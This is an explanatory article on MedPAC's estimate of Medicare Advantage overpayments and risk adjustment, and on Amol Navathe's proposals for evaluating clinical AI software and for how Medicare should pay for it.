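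That answer supports the number, but it doesn't justify calling the whole sum an overpayment. In the example above, the 14 percent would still be right if the plan spent all $1,250 on dental care. Judging whether the benefits are worth the money requires better data on how plans spend it. Patil and Socker report that House committees advanced bills in July 2026 that would make plans disclose more.

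Other critics object to the method. The Healthcare Leadership Council, an industry group, accepted in its *HLC Statement* (2026) that MedPAC had improved its measure of coding but rejected the adjustment for selection. The Better Medicare Alliance had complained in *New Report Exposes MedPAC Methodology Flaws* (2025) that a change of method nearly quadrupled the estimate for 2024 while the programme stayed the same.

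A jump like that is a good reason to treat the figure as approximate, but not to go back to the old method, which left out selection and so assumed that people who join plans cost as much as their scores predict. The estimate has since fallen from 20 percent for 2025 to 14 percent for 2026. Some of that fall may be real, because CMS finished phasing in a stricter list of diagnoses in 2026.

The most serious challenge comes from CMS. Buck (2026), in *Memo*, cited an analysis in which the agency's leaders questioned MedPAC's findings on coding. According to Better Medicare Alliance (2026), CMS used MedPAC's method and found that coding in private plans was closer to that in traditional Medicare than the commission had estimated. If CMS is right, the 14 percent figure is too high, but most of it would probably remain, since coding accounts for the smaller part of it.

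In November 2026, CMS proposed changes to its audits of recorded diagnoses in Medicare Advantage that it expects to recover about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). Days later, it proposed cutting plans' quality bonuses by $100 billion, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*.

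On 22 September 2026, Navathe defended the commission's estimate of Medicare Advantage overpayments at a Better Medicare Alliance forum in Washington, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*. The alliance was a critic of the estimate.

He was speaking there as MedPAC's chair, but he has personally been more favorable to the plans than the estimate might suggest. In his Finance Committee testimony, Navathe credited Medicare Advantage with "substantial innovation" and said that traditional Medicare could not keep up unless Congress acted. He was a paid director of SCAN at the time. In his fee proposal, he also used some of the plans' doctors as a model for everyone else.

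### Repairing risk adjustment

Less than three weeks before the forum, the commission had spent a morning session on how to improve the formula. The discussion covered fairness between plans but not whether Medicare pays plans too much overall. The formula explains only 12 to 19 percent of the variation in individuals' spending. Its errors matter little if they cancel out across a plan's members, but do harm when they consistently favour some plans.

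Johnson compared two plans with equally sick members. One had an average score of 1.035, and the other raised its score to 1.085 by recording more diagnoses. Medicare gives plans a rebate to spend on extra benefits, and the second plan's rebate rose from about $88 to $120 per member per month. The second plan could then offer better dental cover or lower premiums and win members from the first.

Gregory Poulsen, the vice chair, said the damage goes beyond money. He said that if a dollar spent on coding returns four dollars and a dollar spent on managing patients' care returns two, companies will spend on coding.

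The flat 5.9 percent reduction makes competition among insurers less fair. Health Capital's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Under the Microscope* cites MedPAC's finding that 16 percent of members were in plans that coded too lightly to deserve the full reduction. Eight insurers coded more than 20 percent above traditional Medicare. Several commissioners liked the idea of larger reductions for insurers that coded more heavily, but Benedic Ippolito, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, thought it would be awkward to tie the adjustment to particular companies.

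There was wider support for ignoring diagnoses that come only from home assessments and chart reviews. Brian Miller, a physician on the commission, warned that this would favour large insurers, which already have years of records on their members. He suggested an exception for people new to a plan.

MedPAC may also test a formula built on the plans' own records of care. More than half of eligible people are now in private plans, so traditional Medicare is becoming a less suitable guide to the cost of their care. But if every plan exaggerates its members' illnesses by the same amount, the exaggeration will become part of the formula's baseline. Gokhan Metan, a former Humana executive, raised this problem, and Johnson confirmed it.

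Navathe closed the session by asking members to consider how well a formula works among plans separately from how Medicare uses it to set payments. The distinction matters because a new formula could divide the money more fairly among insurers and still leave the whole 14 percent in place. Staff will return to the subject in spring 2027 and may publish a chapter that June. Some lawmakers already want to go further, and Congressman Lloyd Doggett's *Democrats Introduce Saving MEDICARE Act to Stop Insurers' Profiteering Off Medicare* (2026) announced a bill against overpayments with 44 co-sponsors.

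## From prediction software to paying for clinical AI

Navathe worked on prediction software before he wrote about how to regulate it. He had trained as an engineer, and his research on payment already used large sets of insurance claims and patient records. In a 2018 study in *Health Services Research*, his team used software to search doctors' notes on about 49,000 heart patients for seven social problems, such as unstable housing. They found each problem more often in the notes than in the claims.

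His main partner in this work has been Ravi Parikh, an oncologist who was then completing his training at Penn. They and their colleagues trained software on the records of 26,525 people with cancer to predict who would die within six months. About half of the patients it flagged died in that time, compared with 4 percent of all patients. Parikh told Knowledge at Wharton that such software could be accurate and still be a "black box", because researchers could not always tell which variables mattered most.

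### Five standards for prediction software

In February 2019 Parikh, Navathe and Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, published *Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine* in *Science*. The FDA had recently cleared several prediction tools, and the three argued that the agency should ask for proof that such tools benefit patients, as it does for drugs.

One of those tools was the WAVE Clinical Platform, an early-warning system meant to identify hospital patients whose vital signs may soon become unstable, as Glickman (2019) describes in *Rise of the Machines in Cancer and Other Areas of Health Care*. Black (2018) reports in *Predictive Patient Surveillance System Receives FDA Clearance* that in studies at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, six patients in the control group died unexpectedly and none in the trial group did. This evidence is limited, because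 six deaths are very few and staff trying out a new monitor may watch their patients more closely anyway.

The article proposed five standards, summarised in both Axios' *Scientists call for rules on evaluating predictive AI in medicine* (2019) and Medical Xpress' *Health policy analysts call for more stringent rules for AI medical applications* (2019). The first was a meaningful endpoint, a result that matters to patients, such as survival or the number of misdiagnoses. Navathe's later "clinical benefit standard", which requires AI technologies to improve patients' care or outcomes, developed from this idea.

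The second was a suitable benchmark. The authors approved of the FDA's handling of Viz.ai, software that detected strokes on brain scans faster than specialist radiologists. Speed matters because brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Glickman added that regulators should also compare a doctor using the software with either one working alone.

Under the third standard, developers would define each input precisely and train their software on data from a broad range of patients. One hospital may record a patient's heart rate every few seconds and another every four hours, so software trained at the first may fail at the second.

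The fourth was a linked intervention, meaning that a prediction should come with something useful to do about it. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) compare two cases in *From bedside to bench*. A British calculator of heart disease risk helps doctors decide whom to treat, and effective treatment exists. An accurate forecast of psychosis would prevent few cases, because doctors have few effective ways to prevent it.

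Penn's cancer software later went through a test of this kind. In a randomised trial published in 2020, Christopher Manz, Parikh and colleagues sent oncologists lists of high-risk patients with prompts to discuss what those patients wanted from their care. The share of high-risk patients' visits that included such a conversation rose from 4 to 15 percent. In a longer follow-up, fewer patients received cancer drugs near the end of life, but hospice use and deaths in hospital did not change.

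The last standard was a regular audit after clearance, because software can change as it learns and can perform differently in new groups of patients. The authors suggested a system like Sentinel, which the FDA uses to watch for problems with drugs already on sale.

### An alarm that repeats the doctor's suspicion

Navathe uses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show how accurate software can be useless. When a doctor suspects sepsis, she orders blood cultures and antibiotics, which are recorded in the patient's electronic record. Software trained on such records learns that these orders often come before a sepsis diagnosis, so it sends an alarm to the doctor who placed them. In the interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Navathe imagined the doctor replying, "Well, duh. That's why I ordered those tests."

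The alarm would score well on an accuracy test, because most patients with those orders and that diagnosis have sepsis. Parikh added that software trained on doctors' decisions may copy their bad habits.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested for this effect in a 2024 study in *NEJM AI*. They ran a widely used sepsis program on the records of about 77,000 hospital patients and checked how often it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it. With data from the whole hospital stay, it did so 87 percent of the time. With only the data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, it did so 53 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance.

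Other sepsis software may do better. In 2026 the FDA cleared an alarm from Bayesian Health. Company officials call it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before doctors suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. A doctor at MemorialCare, a health system that uses the alarm, told MedCity News (2026) that mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower when staff respond to it. That would be a large benefit if the alarm caused it, but staff chose which alarms to respond to. They may have ignored more of them on chaotic nights or for patients already beyond help, and those patients would have died more often with or without the software. A trial that switched the alarm on in randomly chosen wards would avoid this problem.

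### Software that orders its own tests

Microsoft has since built MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case without waiting for a doctor's orders. Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that it simulates a panel of clinical experts. It starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. A second AI model holds the full case file and supplies the answers.

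Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

This answers part of Navathe's argument. The system cannot just infer what a doctor suspects from the orders in the chart, because it has to decide what to order. This also shows that training on records of human decisions does not limit software to the level of the average doctor. Navathe had not claimed that it must, and he told Axios in 2019 that algorithms already outperformed clinicians in some decisions. The difficulty, he said, was getting such results reliably from data that those clinicians had shaped.

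Doctors still shaped the test cases, however, because they had already investigated each patient, reached a diagnosis and written it up. When the software orders a test that nobody performed, the model with access to the case file has to make up a plausible result. Every case also has a diagnosis to find, whereas many patients in a real emergency department turn out to have nothing serious. A system that is good at finding rare diseases could send some of those patients for needless scans.

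The study therefore provides considerable evidence about diagnosis but no direct evidence about patients' health. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that a hospital study is planned. Better diagnosis will help most where a good treatment exists and doctors now miss the disease or find it late.

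### Bias and its remedies

Obermeyer, the third author of the 2019 article, published a well-known study of algorithmic bias later that year. Health systems were using software to choose patients for extra help, and the software used predicted future costs as a stand-in for how sick each patient was. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Removing the bias would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 18 to 47 percent.

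Navathe and Parikh returned to the subject in 2025 with Madison Coots, Kristin Linn and Sharad Goel, in the *Annual Review of Public Health*. They sorted complaints about racial bias into four kinds: that software uses race as an input (or leaves it out), selects some groups more often, makes more mistakes about some groups, or predicts the wrong thing, as the cost software did. After examining seven disputed algorithms, they concluded that popular remedies for the first three complaints can leave patients of every race worse off.

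Asian Americans tend to develop diabetes at a lower body weight than white Americans do, so a risk score that ignores race will miss some Asian patients who have the disease and send some white patients for tests they don't need. But including race can also harm patients. Older formulas that adjusted for race overestimated kidney function in Black patients and contributed to delays in joining transplant waiting lists, according to research cited in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*.

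The five authors proposed judging each algorithm by its consequences for patients instead of applying one rule about race to all of them. This extends the demand for meaningful endpoints to fairness. Someone must still decide how many needless tests are worth one earlier diagnosis, and people who agree on the facts may disagree.

### What the FDA has done since 2019

Navathe worried that strict standards could keep useful software from reaching patients. He told Knowledge at Wharton that requiring clinical trials of early prototypes would stifle innovation. He wanted standards to tighten as a product matured, with room to experiment at first, trials before wide use, and monitoring afterwards. Hospitals would have to help with the monitoring, because much of the data on how software performs never reaches the FDA.

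The FDA has done more about monitoring and updates than about proof of benefit. Since 2024, its final guidance has let developers get planned software changes approved in advance. Its recent guidance also stresses transparency and oversight throughout a product's life, as the review *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* notes. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its policy on software that advises doctors, so more of this software can be sold without review. Parikh had hoped to attach the five standards to a pilot for certifying software companies in advance, but the FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would need a new law.

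Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For example, the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* for a newer version of WAVE classifies it as a type of patient monitor. Gary Weissman, a critical care doctor at Penn, told The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) that the FDA's pathways are decades old and poorly suited to AI.

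Of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, only 34 had registered prospective trials and only three had been tested on patient outcomes, according to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026). Some of the rest may well help patients, but an insurer deciding whether to pay for one of them cannot tell from its clearance whether it does.

### Why Medicare's fees don't fit software

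In June 2024, while Navathe was its vice chair, MedPAC published a chapter on this problem, *Paying for software technologies in Medicare*, which described the existing rules without recommending new ones. Medicare can pay only for the kinds of care that the law lists, and an app on a patient's phone may not fit any of them. The fixed payment for a hospital stay usually covers software the hospital uses during that stay, so the hospital has a reason to buy only software that is worth the cost.

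Navathe told Penn LDI that this work had led him to write about AI. In January 2026, he and Sita Kottilil published an article in *Health Affairs* arguing that the fee schedule rewards effort over benefit and that AI makes this problem much more costly.

Suppose a fee assumes that a doctor spends 15 minutes reading a heart scan. If software cuts that to five minutes, the doctor can read three times as many scans in the same time, each at the old fee, until CMS lowers it. If the software reads the scan alone, there is no doctor's time to count. A fee based on the software's costs would not work well either, because nearly all those costs come before the first patient. In the invented example below, a program costs $10 million to develop and 10 cents each time it runs.

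| Uses | Cost per use | Developer's total cost | Revenue at $50 per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100.10 | $10.01 million | $5 million |
| 1 million | $10.10 | $10.1 million | $50 million |
| 10 million | $1.10 | $11 million | $500 million |

The same $50 fee leaves the developer with heavy losses at low volume and pays it 45 times its costs at high volume. It also gives the developer and the hospital a strong incentive to run the program on patients who don't need it.

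Prescription drugs have similar costs, since a pill is cheap to make once a company has paid for the research. Drug companies charge what the market will bear, and insurers make patients pay part of the price to discourage unnecessary use. Navathe considers drugs a useful starting point but thinks the comparison fails because AI can change after it goes on sale. A price that matched the benefit of one version may be wrong for the next. Some software, he points out, also acts out of patients' sight, so charging them is less likely to work. He therefore wants the FDA or CMS to set a clinical benefit standard that AI must meet.

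### The routes Medicare has now

Navathe finds fault with each of the few ways a developer can get Medicare to pay extra for its software. One is a temporary add-on payment to hospitals for new technology. To qualify for the inpatient version, a product must add substantially to the cost of care, which may encourage developers to set high prices. Medicare does not weigh the improvement in care against the cost.

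Viz.ai's stroke software was the first AI product to get a Medicare add-on payment for new technology. From late 2020, Medicare paid hospitals up to $1,040 for each patient, while the company charged each hospital a flat fee of about $25,000 a year. At the full rate, a hospital would have recovered that fee after 25 patients. When Bayesian Health announced the clearance of its sepsis alarm, it told hospitals that Medicare might soon pay extra for cases in which they used it.

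The second option is a billing code on the physician fee schedule, which brings back the problem of measuring labour. When CMS priced the first code for software that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor, it had no good way to value the program, so it copied the practice costs of a service for modifying contact lenses. Since 2025 CMS has also had codes for some digital mental health treatments, but it lets its regional contractors set the price of the software. Neither kind of code requires proof that one product works better than another.

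Coverage with Evidence Development comes closest to what Navathe wants. Under this policy, Medicare pays for a promising but unproven service only if patients join an approved trial or registry. He told Penn LDI that it may be the only current way to consider clinical effectiveness, but CMS has seldom used it because it is complicated and slow. The delay is a particular problem for software, because a developer may replace the version under study before the results arrive. Navathe concluded that Congress may need to give CMS new powers to consider effectiveness when deciding whether to cover AI and how much to pay for it.

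### Other plans, and the effect on costs

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, reached a similar conclusion after a workshop in May 2026 with health systems, insurers, developers and investors. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) warns that fee-for-service payment would let spending on AI grow far faster than the cost of providing it. PHTI wants payment to depend on results, with prices that start high enough to attract developers and fall as use grows.

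PHTI worries more than Navathe does that good software will go unused. It cites a survey of 276 organisations with accountable care contracts in which only a third had adopted digital tools for a high-priority chronic condition, although full-risk groups should want any tool that saves money. Retraining staff is expensive, and a group with several insurers may gain from only some of its patients. Slow adoption would be a problem for Navathe's plan to set fees by what full-risk doctors do, because the formula would treat a useful program they hadn't yet adopted as overpriced.

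CMS began its own experiment, ACCESS, in July 2026. The ten-year programme has more than 150 participating organisations and pays them to manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. Medicare pays half the money in advance and holds back the rest until it sees results. The rates are low, so participants have a strong incentive to automate. ACCESS does not require Medicare to value each piece of software, but it works only where someone can measure the result and credit it to the programme. That is much harder in ordinary primary care, where a patient may have five conditions and five doctors.

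Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business propose paying physicians for the care they deliver and letting them buy AI tools out of that money. This would keep a doctor responsible for what the software does, but it would also limit the savings from software that needs no doctor. Navathe and PHTI think current fees are least suited to that kind of software.

Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, shares Navathe's concern about the cost of AI. In September 2026 Oz said that AI would raise costs at first because it would "turbocharge" billing, though he expected savings later (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). A clinical benefit standard would do little about these added costs, because vendors of software that finds more diagnoses to bill for don't claim that it improves anyone's health. Medicare would have to control the costs through audits and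 changes to risk adjustment.
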